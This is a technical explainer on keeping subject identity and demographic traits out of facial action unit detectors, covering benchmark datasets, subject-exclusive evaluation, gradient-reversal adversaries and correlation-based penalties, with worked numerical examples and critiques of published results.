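# Removing subject identity and demographic traits from learned facial features

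## Why face models learn who is in the picture

Facial behaviour analysis is a branch of computer vision in which software detects muscle movements, expressions, or states such as pain from pictures of a face. The software learns from labelled pictures of real people, but those pictures also show the shape of each face, the person's age and skin tone, and the light in the room. Researchers have developed several ways to keep this extra information out of what a model learns. Most add a penalty during training, and a few correct the model afterwards. The usual aim is a model that works as well on strangers as on the people in its training data, and another is equal accuracy across demographic groups.

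Most of this work is on detecting action units. The Facial Action Coding System, a manual by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, breaks expressions down into action units (AUs), visible facial muscle movements. AU12 pulls the lip corners, as in a smile; AU4 lowers the brow; AU24 presses the lips together. An AU detector takes one video frame and returns the probability that each of about a dozen AUs is present.

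Such a detector has two parts. The encoder, a large network, turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. The detector in *Identity-based Adversarial Training of Deep CNNs for Facial Action Unit Recognition* (Zhang, Zhai and Yin, 2018) has 2,048 of them. The head, a much smaller network, turns the features into one probability p per AU. Training adjusts both networks to lower a loss, which for a single AU in a single frame is −log p if the movement is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. The features therefore come to hold whatever lowers the loss on the training frames, even if it isn't a muscle movement.

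A nuisance variable is anything that affects the image but should not affect the prediction, such as the subject's identity or skin tone.

### Many frames, few people

AU detectors are typically trained on one dataset at a time from a short list, as Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) observe in *OpenAHBU*, a paper on an open-source face analysis toolkit. Three datasets recur in work on identity. BP4D holds video of 41 people doing eight tasks meant to draw out real emotion, such as watching film clips, playing games and putting a hand in cold water. Expert coders labelled the most expressive 20 seconds of each of the 328 videos. BP4D+ is a similar dataset of 140 people, with four labelled tasks each. For DISFA, 27 people were each filmed watching a four-minute video, and coders graded every AU in every frame from 0 to 5.

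The datasets are small because labelling takes so long. Tu, Yang and Hsu (2019) estimate in *IdenNet* that training an annotator takes six months, and that labelling each minute of video then takes at least an hour. At that rate, BP4D's 109 labelled minutes took at least 109 hours.

| Dataset | People | Labelled frames | Frames per person | People in each test fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 41 | about 140,000 | about 3,400 | 13 or 14 (three folds) |
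| BP4D+ | 140 | about 192,000 | about 1,400 | 35 (four folds) |
| DISFA | 27 | 130,815 | 4,845 | 9 (three folds) |

The sizes of BP4D and BP4D+ and the numbers of folds come from *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding* (Ning, Salah and Ertugrul, 2024). The exact DISFA count comes from *UAU-Net* (2026), another AU detector. Ning and colleagues write that each subject has "hundreds" of annotated images, but their totals give between 1,400 and 4,800 per subject. Many of these images are nearly identical. BP4D has roughly 21 labelled frames per second of labelled video, so neighbouring frames are only about a twentieth of a second apart.

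### Identity as a shortcut

With a third of BP4D set aside for testing, about 27 people remain for training. Given thousands of pictures of each person, a modern network can easily tell them apart, and it can use hair, clothing and background as well as the face. Recognizing the person helps it predict facial movements, because people differ in how often they make a given movement.

Suppose half the people in a training set smile in 80% of their frames and the other half in 20%. A smile detector that uses no information from the image does best by predicting 50% for every frame, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.69. A detector that identifies the person but ignores the mouth can predict 80% or 20% accordingly, which lowers the loss to 0.50. For a new person, the features place the face near some training face, and the head predicts the smile rate of the matching training subject. If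 the resemblance is unrelated to how often the new person smiles, the expected loss is 0.92, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a simple pattern that holds in the training data but fails outside it.

People in the real datasets do differ in this way. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, randomly divided the people in BP4D+ into thirds four times and found that AU12 was present in 53% to 63% of the frames, depending on the third. Each third has about 60,000 frames, so if the frames were independent draws, the share would vary by well under one percentage point. It varies by ten points because each third is really a sample of about 47 people.

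Ning and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the person from a trained AU detector's features 83% of the time. The features therefore contain identity information, but the detector may not use it as a shortcut, since the AU head could ignore it. Testing whether identity does harm requires removing it and measuring how accuracy changes on new people.

### Why the number of people is the limit

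In survey statistics, a standard formula gives the effective sample size of clustered data. If each person supplies m frames, and two frames of the same person have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average the m frames are worth only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. BP4D has 3,400 frames per person, so with a modest ρ of 0.1, each person is worth about ten independent frames and the whole dataset about 400. Doubling the number of people would double that total, but doubling the frames per person would barely change it, because one person can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent frames.

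Experiments on AU detectors support the same conclusion. Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015), in *How much training data for facial action unit detection?*, used over 350,000 frames of 80 people. Classifiers using features of the skin's appearance improved steadily as the number of training subjects rose from 8 to 64, whether each person contributed 450 frames or 3,600. Results were mixed for features describing only the face's shape. Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues (2021), in *Which CNNs and Training Settings to Choose for Action Unit Detection?*, repeated the comparison on about 55,000 videos from more than 90 countries, using a small neural network that learned its own features. Accuracy barely changed when they used all of each person's frames instead of a fifth of them, but it rose when the same number of frames came from five times as many people.

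Both studies used models far smaller than current ones, which often start from an encoder pretrained on millions of unlabelled faces. Pretraining exposes the encoder to many more people, but it adds no people with AU labels, and the model learns from those labels to associate a particular face with frequent smiling.

### Scoring a detector on strangers

If researchers split the frames at random, nearly every test frame would have a neighbour a fraction of a second away in the training set, and a detector that had memorised faces would score very well. Researchers therefore use a subject-exclusive split, in which no person appears in both the training and test sets. To use all the data, they apply cross-validation. They divide the people into three or four groups, called folds, train on all but one fold, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. They then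 report the average score.

The split keeps each person in one fold, but the folds can still differ in an AU's base rate, the share of frames in which it is present. Hinduja and colleagues give base rates of 58% for AU12 and 4% for AU24 in BP4D+, while the rate for AU12 is 24% in DISFA. The base rate also depends on the intensity at which an AU counts as present. On DISFA's 0-to-5 scale, Zhang and colleagues count any intensity above 0, whereas Ning and colleagues start at 2, so the two papers evaluate against different labels for the same video.

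Plain accuracy is uninformative when labels are rare, so the standard score is F1. For example, an AU might be present in 50 of 1,000 frames, and a detector might flag 60 frames, 30 of them correctly.

- Precision, the share of flagged frames that are right, is 30/60 = 0.50.
- Recall, the share of true cases that the detector finds, is 30/50 = 0.60.
- F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.545, or 54.5 points out of 100.

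The detector's accuracy is 95%, since it makes 30 false alarms and misses 20 cases. A detector that never flags anything also has an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 is zero.

F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate. A detector that flags every frame scores 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate. At BP4D+'s rates, that detector would score 73 points on AU12 and under 8 on AU24. Changing the people in the test fold changes the base rate and therefore the score. For AU24, the base rate ranged from 2.6% to 5.5% across folds, and Hinduja and colleagues saw the F1 of the same network design range from 10 to 32.

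### The case for using identity

Not everyone agrees that identity is a nuisance. Tu and colleagues give the example of a wrinkled forehead, which may mean surprise on a young face but may be how an old face looks at rest. A detector cannot distinguish the two from a single frame without information about the person's identity or age, so it needs a reference for that person.

Practical systems have long adjusted for the individual face. OpenFace, a widely used free toolkit, estimates a person's neutral face from the median of their features over a video and subtracts it from every frame, as *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* describes. This works if most frames are neutral. The Selective Transfer Machine, an older method that Tu and colleagues review, trains a new classifier for each person and gives more weight to the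 training examples that resemble that person. Tu and colleagues' own network has a branch that learns to place pictures of the same person close together, using a large collection of celebrity photographs. The network subtracts that branch's output from the AU features before they reach the prediction head. More recently, *CLIP-AUTT* (2026) adapts a model at test time to each of ten target people in three datasets of pain, stress and similar states. Several of these methods have beaten generic detectors.

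Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such results, but reply that the person-specific methods mostly relied on hand-designed features, and that a network trained on a few dozen people will overfit if it memorises them. Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different uses of the same information. Memorising that person 12 smiles a lot does not help with person 42, but knowing what person 42 looks like at rest does, and a system can estimate that from new video without any labels. Subtracting a person's neutral face also makes the features depend less on who the person is, which is also the purpose of the training penalties. The two positions conflict when only a single frame is available, because an encoder that must discard everything about the person may then lose the information needed to interpret the wrinkles.

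### Identity and demographic traits are different problems

Researchers can apply the same penalty to identity or to a demographic trait. Papers often switch from one to the other with little comment, although the two differ in ways that determine what the penalty can achieve.

Identity has one value per person, and the values have no order. Under a subject-exclusive split, nobody in the test set appears in the training set, so a classifier trained to identify 27 people has no output for anyone in the test set. A method that hides identity from this classifier hides the differences among those 27 people, but it may not hide the differences among other people.

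Age, sex and skin tone take few values. Age and skin tone are also ordered, so mistaking age 30 for 35 is a smaller error than mistaking it for 70. The same values apply to the new faces in the test set. An engineer can therefore remove skin tone from the features during training, check whether they still contain it in the test set using the same categories, and compare error rates across groups.

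Identity and demographic traits are also linked. A person has one skin tone and, within a recording session, one age, so features that revealed nothing about who a person is would reveal nothing about skin tone either. Removing only skin tone, however, could still leave information that distinguishes people who share one.

In small datasets, identity and demographic traits are hard to separate in practice. *FIELDS* (2025), a face reconstruction method, sorted BP4D's 41 people into six groups by race and sex and put one person from each group into validation and one into test. The 29 people left for training included no Asian men, no Black men, and only four Black women. With four people in a group, a model can hardly distinguish the traits the group shares from those of the individuals. The problem is worse for age because everyone in BP4D is under 30, according to Tu and colleagues, so a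 middle-aged face is as unfamiliar to a model trained on it as a new identity. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a survey by Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, attributes the same gap across laboratory datasets to their narrow pools of participants.

### Hidden information and better accuracy

Claims about removing identity tend to conflate two questions that need separate tests. The first is whether identity can still be read from the features of people who were absent from training. This test uses only the features, and checks whether a classifier or a simple distance can tell if two images of such people show the same person. The second is whether the detector gets better at its task on new people, which is measured by F1 on a subject-exclusive split.

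Neither result implies the other. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would hide identity perfectly but detect nothing. A penalty can raise F1 merely by slowing overfitting, as many forms of interference with training do, without making a stranger's features any less recognisable. If the forehead example is typical, hiding a person completely could lower F1. Which test matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to share features in place of patients' faces needs the identity removed, and a higher F1 doesn't show that it has been. For a laboratory that only wants a better smile detector, F1 is enough.

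## Training features against an identity classifier

One way to keep identity out of the features is to train a second classifier, called the adversary, to recognise people from them, while training the encoder to make it fail. The adversary needs no extra data, since every frame in an AU dataset comes with a subject number. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method to AU detection in 2018, and Ning and colleagues have since argued that it needs a much stronger penalty than Zhang's team used.

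### From domains to people

The method comes from domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data that differ from its training data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky used labelled images from one source, such as computer-drawn digits, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs of house numbers. They added a head that guesses which source an image came from, and trained the encoder to lower the digit head's loss while raising this domain head's loss. If no classifier can tell from the features which source an image came from, a digit classifier that works on one source should also work on the other. Ganin, Lempitsky and others restated the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), whose title gave it its usual name.

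Early results were mixed, though the gains were often large. Ganin and Lempitsky blended handwritten digits into colour photographs, and a network trained on the plain digits read 57% of the blended ones correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 81%, compared with 99% for a network trained on labelled blended digits. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy from 59% to 71%. The method failed in the opposite direction.

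Zhang and colleagues treated each person in the training set as a domain, so the domain head becomes an identity head with one output per training subject, about 27 for BP4D.

Treating each training subject as a domain weakens the theory behind the method. By a known bound, a classifier's error in the target domain is at most its error in the source domain, plus half a measure of distance between the two sets of features, plus a constant. A well-trained domain head estimates this distance, and training the encoder against the head shrinks it. But the argument needs target images during training, and Zhang and colleagues have none, because the people in the test fold belong to no training domain. Training the encoder until the head cannot tell the 27 training subjects apart therefore does not guarantee a low error on a new person.

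An engineer who has unlabelled video of the new people could add each of them as another domain, because training the identity head only requires knowing which frames show the same person. This would restore the original setting, but the model would need retraining for every new group.

### One training step

Zhang and colleagues process 50 frames at a time. With 27 training subjects, one step goes as follows.

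1. The encoder turns each frame into features, and both heads receive the same features.
2. The AU head outputs a probability for each AU. The task loss L_AU is the cross-entropy, averaged over the AUs.
3. The identity head outputs 27 scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to 1. The identity loss L_ID is −ln q, where q is the probability given to the right person. A head that gives everyone 1/27 has a loss of ln 27, or 3.30. A head that gives the right person 90% has a loss of 0.11.
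4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of each loss for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
5. Each part of the network updates its weights by its own rule, where μ is the learning rate:
   - AU head: w ← w − μ · ∂L_AU/∂w
   - Identity head: w ← w − μ · ∂L_ID/∂w
   - Encoder: w ← w − μ · (∂L_AU/∂w − λ · ∂L_ID/∂w)

Each head's update lowers its own loss. The minus sign before λ makes the encoder's update raise the identity loss while lowering the task loss. After training, the engineer discards the identity head.

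Standard training software updates every weight to reduce the same loss, so the encoder's rule is awkward to program. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain head, which they write as a "pseudo-function" R. On the forward pass the layer returns its input unchanged (R(x) = x), and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ (dR/dx = −λ). No real function satisfies both equations, but the layer works because software computes the two passes separately. The programmer inserts the layer, adds the two losses and trains as usual.

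The gradient reversal layer in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* multiplies the gradient by −1, so λ has to be applied elsewhere. Multiplying the identity loss by λ shrinks the identity head's own updates as well as the reversed gradient that reaches the encoder. At λ = 0.02 under plain gradient descent, the head's steps would be a fiftieth as long, and the encoder would be training against a classifier that has barely learned to recognise anyone.

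Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ from 0 to 1 during training because a new domain head guesses at random, so its gradients are mostly noise at first. They set λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. This brings λ to 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point.

### A single weight

Suppose that for one encoder weight the task gradient is 0.10 and the identity gradient is −0.40. Raising the weight would then slightly worsen AU detection and make the person easier to recognise. The combined gradient is

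0.10 − λ × (−0.40) = 0.10 + 0.40λ.

The gradient is 0.108 at λ = 0.02 and 0.90 at λ = 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.00108 under the weak penalty and by 0.009 under the strong one, compared with 0.001 without an adversary. The weak penalty makes the step 8% larger, and the strong one makes it nine times as large.

In this case, lowering the weight serves both goals. If the identity gradient were +0.40, lowering the weight would help AU detection but also make the person easier to recognise. The combined gradient would be 0.10 − 0.40λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.25. At λ = 2 it would be −0.70, so the update would raise the weight and make AU detection worse on those frames. A strong penalty can therefore remove useful information where the same weights support both AU detection and identity recognition.

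Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with a plus sign in place of the minus, so that the encoder learned to recognise people as well as AUs. This is ordinary multi-task learning, in which tasks share features in the hope that each helps the other. The identity loss fell quickly in this model but stayed higher in the adversarial model, where the two goals conflicted. Zhang and colleagues report that the adversarial model detected AUs better than either the multi-task model or one with no identity head.

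### Why confident mistakes are a problem

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the identity loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the identity head gives the right person. This loss has no upper limit. At q = 0.001 it is 6.9, about twice the 3.30 that results from giving every person equal probability. The encoder is therefore pushed to make the head confidently wrong rather than to remove the information it uses to identify people.

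The head can make confident mistakes while the features still contain identity information. Suppose the encoder changes in a way that swaps the positions of person 3's and person 7's features. The head now mislabels both people with high confidence, but the features separate them as well as before, and a few more training steps would teach the head the new arrangement. A head that has fully adapted to the current features never has a loss above 3.30, because it could always ignore them and give each of the 27 people a probability of 1/27. A loss above 3.30 shows only that the head has not yet adapted to the encoder's changes.

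The two networks can also keep adjusting to each other without ever converging. In a standard toy example, one player chooses x to make the product xy small while another chooses y to make it large. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size μ simultaneously, each step multiplies their squared distance from that point by 1 + μ², so they spiral outwards. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example explains why adversarial training has a reputation for instability. In speech synthesis, *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) warns that an outlier can send too large a gradient through the reversal layer, and describes clipping (capping the gradient at a maximum size) as a remedy.

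A very good head causes the opposite problem, because the gradient from a softmax head shrinks as its error shrinks. A head that assigns 99% probability to the right person sends back almost no gradient, even though the person is then easiest to identify from the features. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of methods for learning from few labels, lists this vanishing gradient as a weakness of gradient reversal.

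Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative objective in which the domain head trains on the true labels while the encoder trains to make the head output the wrong label. With two domains, this means training the encoder on swapped labels. They expected this objective to give stronger gradients early in training, but saw no significant improvement.

Maximum-entropy adversarial training instead trains the encoder to make the identity head's predictions uniform. The entropy of those predictions, −Σ q_k ln q_k over all people k, is 0 when the head assigns all probability to one person and reaches its maximum, 3.30 for 27 people, when all the probabilities are equal. The head still trains on the true labels, but the encoder minimises L_AU − λ × entropy. With 27 people, the entropy term can lower this loss by at most 3.30λ, and a confident wrong prediction lowers it no more than an equally confident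 right one.

The difference is easiest to see with two people. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes on the gap between the head's two scores. A positive number means the objective moves the head away from the right person, and a negative number means it moves the head back towards that person.

| Probability on the right person | Reversed cross-entropy | Swapped labels | Maximum entropy |
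|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Reversed cross-entropy gives its largest gradient when the head is already wrong, while swapped labels give theirs when the head is right but keep pushing its prediction past 50%. Only the maximum-entropy objective stops at 50% and corrects an overshoot, though its gradient is small when the head is almost certain (top row).

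If one identity head guesses uniformly, the features may still contain identity, because a larger head might find it. And if some people smile more than others, even features that encode only the smile will let a head identify people slightly better than chance, so making its guesses perfectly uniform would reduce AU accuracy somewhat.

### How strong the penalty should be

Both AU papers use the reversed cross-entropy, but they weight it differently. Zhang and colleagues used a two-layer identity head and tried weights from 0.008 to 0.08, which changed the course of training "dramatically". The best weight was 0.01 on the split they plotted, and their main BP4D results use 0.02. The axis of their identity-loss plot runs from about 1.5 to 3 for all five weights, mostly below the 3.30 of an uninformed guess, so the head apparently kept recognising the training subjects to some extent. The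 loss also dropped early in training, which they attribute to keeping the weight constant.

Ning and colleagues argue that this is too weak, because identity is so easy to learn that only a large reversed gradient can counteract it. They recommend a single linear layer as the identity head and a λ of 2 for BP4D, 1 for BP4D+ and 0.5 for DISFA. Their encoder is also much more modern, a large vision transformer pretrained on nine million face images. They tested six values of λ on one BP4D fold, keeping other settings the same.

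| λ | F1 | Epoch of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.33 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 68.60 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 68.63 | 11 |
| 1 | 69.26 | 20 |
| 2 | 69.57 | 21 |
| 3 | 69.47 | 27 |

F1 rises with λ up to 2 and then levels off, for a total gain of 1.24 points, while the time to convergence grows about tenfold. Ning and colleagues saw the same pattern on a BP4D+ fold, where the model without an adversary converged at epoch 3 (the third pass through the training data) with an F1 of 65.45, and the adversarial one at epoch 15 with 66.66. They conclude that the plain model quickly finds a solution based on identity, and that the adversary forces the encoder to find a better one.

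The slow convergence fits that explanation, but it would also fit a penalty that only slows overfitting. One control that would help separate the two is to assign the training frames at random to 27 fake people and train against a head that learns those labels. If F1 rose as much as before, the gain would come from slower overfitting. The sweep over λ has no such control, so it shows that the penalty helps on this fold but not that it does so by removing identity.

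The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Ning and colleagues report two baselines. The sweep lists 68.33 for λ = 0 (no adversary), but another table lists 68.81 for what appears to be the same model on the same fold. The gain at λ = 2 is 1.24 points over the lower baseline but only 0.76 over the higher one, and the models with λ = 0.02 and 0.2 score slightly below the higher baseline.

The likeliest reason is different training settings. In *FMAE-IAT*, the code release by Ning, Salah and Onal Ertugrul (2024), the BP4D command for λ = 0 uses a base learning rate of 0.0002 and 20 epochs, while the command for λ = 2 uses 0.0005 and 30 epochs. The lower baseline may come from running the plain model with settings chosen for the adversarial one. If so, 68.81 is the fairer comparison, since each method then has settings that suit it. The release specifies three random seeds, but the tables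 give one number per setting and no spread, so a reader can't tell how much of a half-point difference is due to chance.

The choice of epoch may also inflate the scores. The released commands take a training file and a test file but no validation file, and the paper defines the convergence epoch by F1. The paper therefore probably reports each model's best epoch as judged on the test subjects. This would raise every score in the table, perhaps unequally. A model that improves slowly and then levels off has more epochs near its best than one that peaks at epoch 2, so it has more chances to score well by luck. Zhang and colleagues' results may have the same problem, since they stopped training early and plotted validation curves on a split of the same cross-validation.

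Ganin and Lempitsky suggested choosing λ without target labels by looking for low task error on the source data and high domain-head error. This doesn't carry over easily to AU detection, because a model that has memorised its training subjects also has low task error on them. Choosing λ reliably requires holding a few more people out of training, and in a dataset of 27 people, each one held out noticeably shrinks the training set.

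### How deep the identity head should be

Ning and colleagues also varied the depth of the identity head, with λ fixed at 2.

| Layers in the identity head | F1 | Identity loss | Epoch of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 69.57 | 0.152 | 21 |
| 2 (as in Zhang and colleagues) | 69.00 | 0.096 | 7 |
| 3 | 68.90 | 0.085 | 6 |

The deeper heads recognise people better, so their loss is lower. Ning and colleagues argue that a linear head is necessary because a low loss produces a small reversed gradient, and so a weak penalty.

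Using a linear identity head goes against the reasoning behind Ganin and Lempitsky's original method, which needs a domain head that can detect any difference the task head could exploit. They used three layers in most of their experiments. A linear head only penalises identity information that a linear classifier can detect. Ning and colleagues found that deeper heads could still recognise subjects from the features of a model trained with a strong penalty, so much of the identity information may have shifted into a form the linear head couldn't detect.

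A linear adversary is defensible, however, because the AU head in their network is also linear. If all 27 people had the same average feature vector, a linear AU head would have to give them all the same average score, so it couldn't use differences in how often people smile. A linear adversary therefore targets the kind of identity information that this AU head can use. A deeper one also targets information that the AU head can't use directly, and may damage useful features in the process. On this view, a linear adversary suits someone who wants a better AU detector, but is a poor choice for hiding identity from a determined attacker.

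The F1 differences are too small to settle the question. The linear head beats the two-layer one by 0.57 points, and the paper's two baselines differ by 0.48.

### What an identity loss of 0.152 means

The training is meant to make the adversary fail to identify people. The identity loss should show whether it did, but interpreting that number requires knowing which formula produced it. The paper uses "CE", for cross-entropy, for both the AU loss and the identity loss. For AUs, this has to mean binary cross-entropy, with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each AU, because several can be present at once. For identity, it could mean binary cross-entropy with one yes-or-no prediction per person, or the softmax version that Zhang and colleagues use.

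With softmax, a loss of 0.152 would be very low. A uniform guess among 27 people gives a loss of 3.30, while 0.152 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% on the right person. The encoder would then have failed to prevent even the linear head it was trained against from identifying the training subjects.

With one yes-or-no question per person and the loss averaged over the outputs, the same number is unremarkable. A head that outputs 1/27 for each of 27 people has an average loss of 0.158, and with 28 people the figure is 0.154. But the released BP4D commands give the head 41 outputs, one for everyone in the dataset. The head can learn to output nearly 0 for the 13 or 14 people missing from training, which lowers the loss at chance to about 0.105. The linear head's loss of 0.152 was therefore worse than chance, which can happen when a head lags behind its encoder. The deeper heads, at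 0.096 and 0.085, did slightly better than chance.

The yes-or-no reading is more plausible. Ning and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the features after adversarial training, and it recognised people only 28% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a linear head that assigns the right person 86% probability during training. But the yes-or-no reading, if correct, undercuts their explanation for the linear head's advantage. A head near chance still sends back a large gradient for its size, so a vanished gradient can't explain the deeper heads' lower F1.

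It would also change the disagreement over strength. Near a uniform guess, averaging over 41 yes-or-no questions gives the softmax gradient divided by 41, so a λ of 2 would correspond to 2/41, or 0.049, on Zhang and colleagues' scale. The equivalent would be 0.007 for BP4D+, with 140 outputs and a λ of 1, and 0.019 for DISFA, with 27 outputs and a λ of 0.5.

| Dataset | λ in Ning and colleagues | Outputs of the identity head | Equivalent softmax weight |
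|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 2 | 41 | 0.049 |
| BP4D+ | 1 | 140 | 0.007 |
| DISFA | 0.5 | 27 | 0.019 |

Zhang and colleagues searched from 0.008 to 0.08, so the "strong" penalties would fall within that range or just below it. The λ = 0.02 row in the sweep, which Ning and colleagues label as Zhang and colleagues' setting, would be equivalent to 0.0005, 40 times weaker than the setting Zhang and colleagues actually used. The two groups would then roughly agree on strength, and their remaining disagreement would be about the depth of the head. The comparison is only approximate, because the encoders and training procedures also differ, and it is invalid if the identity loss is softmax.

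When adapting either recipe, λ means little without the formula for the identity loss, so it is safer to compare the sizes of the task and identity gradients that reach the encoder. In the worked example, the identity gradient was four times the task gradient before weighting, so a λ of 0.25 made them equal. With a different loss formula or number of subjects, the same λ would give a different balance.

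### Adversaries without identity labels

All of these methods require labels for who is in each frame. These are easy to get in a laboratory dataset, but large collections of expression photographs from the internet often lack them. *Decoupling Identity Confounders for Enhanced Facial Expression Recognition* (Aquib, 2025) describes DICE-FER, which does not need identity labels. It trains on pairs of images with something in common, such as the same expression, and splits the features into a part that the two images share and a part that belongs to only one of them. The shared part is meant to represent the expression, and the exclusive part the identity.

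DICE-FER trains on pairs of photographs that show the same expression. It maximises the mutual information between the shared parts of a pair, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. Its adversary does not classify people but is used to minimise the mutual information between the expression part and the identity part. This avoids the problem of a head with exactly 27 outputs and the need to generate new face images, which some earlier methods for separating identity from expression relied on. The drawback is that "identity" becomes loosely defined. Lighting, camera angle and background can also differ between two photographs of the same expression, so the identity part may hold all of them, and good separation on this measure need not mean that information about the person in particular has been removed from the expression features.

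## Penalising correlation between features and the nuisance

An identity classifier's loss treats every wrong class alike, which does not suit ordered traits such as age and skin tone, so an adversary for these traits should predict a number. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built such an adversary in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* and scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the true values. They called the method BR-Net (Bias-Resilient Neural Network), and their theorem about what such a penalty removes also applies to identity. Other researchers use no adversary and calculate the dependence between features and nuisance directly from each training batch.

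### An adversary scored by correlation

BR-Net has an encoder, a task head and an adversary. The adversary reads the features of a frame and outputs a number b̂, its estimate of the nuisance b. Its loss is

L_b = −corr²(b, b̂),

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation, the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. With several nuisance variables, the loss adds up one such term for each. Squaring makes a correlation of −1 count as much as +1, so the loss is 0 when the predictions have no linear relation to the truth and −1 when they follow it perfectly. The adversary trains to lower L_b, while the encoder trains to lower the task loss plus λ × corr².

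Mean squared error, the more obvious loss for a numeric trait such as age, fails when the encoder trains to raise it, because the encoder can do so without limit and without removing any information. Suppose three people are 20, 30 and 40 years old and the adversary predicts all three ages exactly. If the encoder shifts its features so that every prediction rises by 100 years, the mean squared error jumps from 0 to 10,000, but the features still reveal age as well as before, and the adversary can recover by subtracting 100. The correlation between predicted and true ages stays at 1, because adding a constant to the predictions doesn't change it.

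Like the maximum-entropy objective, the squared correlation has a natural stopping point, because its gradient, 2 × corr × (the gradient of corr), is zero when the correlation is zero.

Adeli and colleagues take turns between the networks instead of reversing a gradient. One training iteration has three updates:

1. The encoder and the task head lower the task loss.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the adversary raises corr².
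3. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder lowers corr².

Cross-entropy is an average over single frames, but a correlation is defined only for a group of frames, so BR-Net calculates it over each batch, which adds noise. Two unrelated quantities measured on n frames have an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1), which is 0.02 for a batch of 50 and 0.11 for a batch of 10. A small batch therefore shows some correlation even when the features contain nothing about the nuisance.

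### What zero correlation guarantees

A feature can have zero correlation with the nuisance and still determine it exactly. Let a feature f take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let the nuisance be b = f². The covariance is the average of f × b minus the product of the averages of f and b, or 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. An adversary can detect this dependence by learning to output f², which has a correlation of 1 with b, and the encoder then receives the full penalty.

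The theorem generalises this. It says that b is mean independent of the features if and only if the covariance of b with φ(f) is zero for every function φ. Mean independence is the condition

E[b | f] = E[b] for every value of f,

so that knowing the features never changes the expected value of the nuisance. One direction is easy: if the average of b is the same whatever the features are, no function of the features can rise and fall with it. For the other direction, take φ(f) = E[b | f], the best possible prediction of b. The covariance of this prediction with b equals the prediction's own variance. If the covariance is zero, the prediction never varies, which is mean independence.

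In training, the adversary takes the place of "every function", so the guarantee holds only if the adversary is large enough and trained well enough to come close to the best prediction. In BR-Net's test on synthetic images, the adversary had one hidden layer of 16 units.

Mean independence is also weaker than full independence. With the roles in the example swapped, b takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and f = b². When f is 1, b is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and when f is 0, b is 0. The average of b is 0 in both cases, so mean independence holds and no adversary that predicts b as a number can beat chance. Yet f reveals whether b is 0. If b were a position on a skin tone scale, these features would separate people in the middle of the scale from people at both ends, and BR-Net's loss would not penalise this.

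Adeli and colleagues wrongly conclude that if b is mean independent of the features, any yes-or-no prediction made from the features is fully independent of b. A classifier that outputs f answers yes for everyone with b = −1 or 1 and no for everyone with b = 0. A smile detector could therefore meet the mean-independence condition and still behave differently for people in the middle of the scale than for people at either end.

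The gap closes if the nuisance is coded as a set of indicators. For identity, let b₁ be 1 when the frame shows person 1 and 0 otherwise, and so on for all 27 training subjects. The average of an indicator is a probability, so mean independence for person k becomes

P(person k | f) = P(person k).

If this holds for every k, knowing the features does not change the probability of any identity, so the features and identity are fully independent. Six indicators would do the same for six skin types. For identity, a perfect adversary scored by correlation would therefore give the same guarantee as a perfect identity classifier, and both would cover only the people in the training set. Adeli and colleagues did not test the method on identity.

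### BR-Net's experiments

The synthetic test used 1,024 images with four bright blobs each. One magnitude, σ_A, controlled two of the blobs, and another, σ_B, controlled the other two. In half of the images both magnitudes lay between 1 and 4, and in the other half between 3 and 6. The task was to tell the two groups apart by σ_A, with σ_B as the nuisance. A plain network reached nearly 95% accuracy on the training images, and BR-Net nearly 90%. Adeli and colleagues state that σ_A alone allows at most 90%, so the plain network must have used σ_B.

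The plain network probably did use σ_B, but the ranges imply a lower ceiling on accuracy without it. A third of the images in each group have σ_A between 3 and 4, which doesn't indicate the group. Guessing gets half of those wrong, so the maximum accuracy is 83% using σ_A alone and 94% using both magnitudes. BR-Net's 90% suggests that it still used σ_B a little or had memorised some images. The dependence of its features on σ_B did fall steeply during training, whereas an adversary with a squared-error loss gave unstable results.

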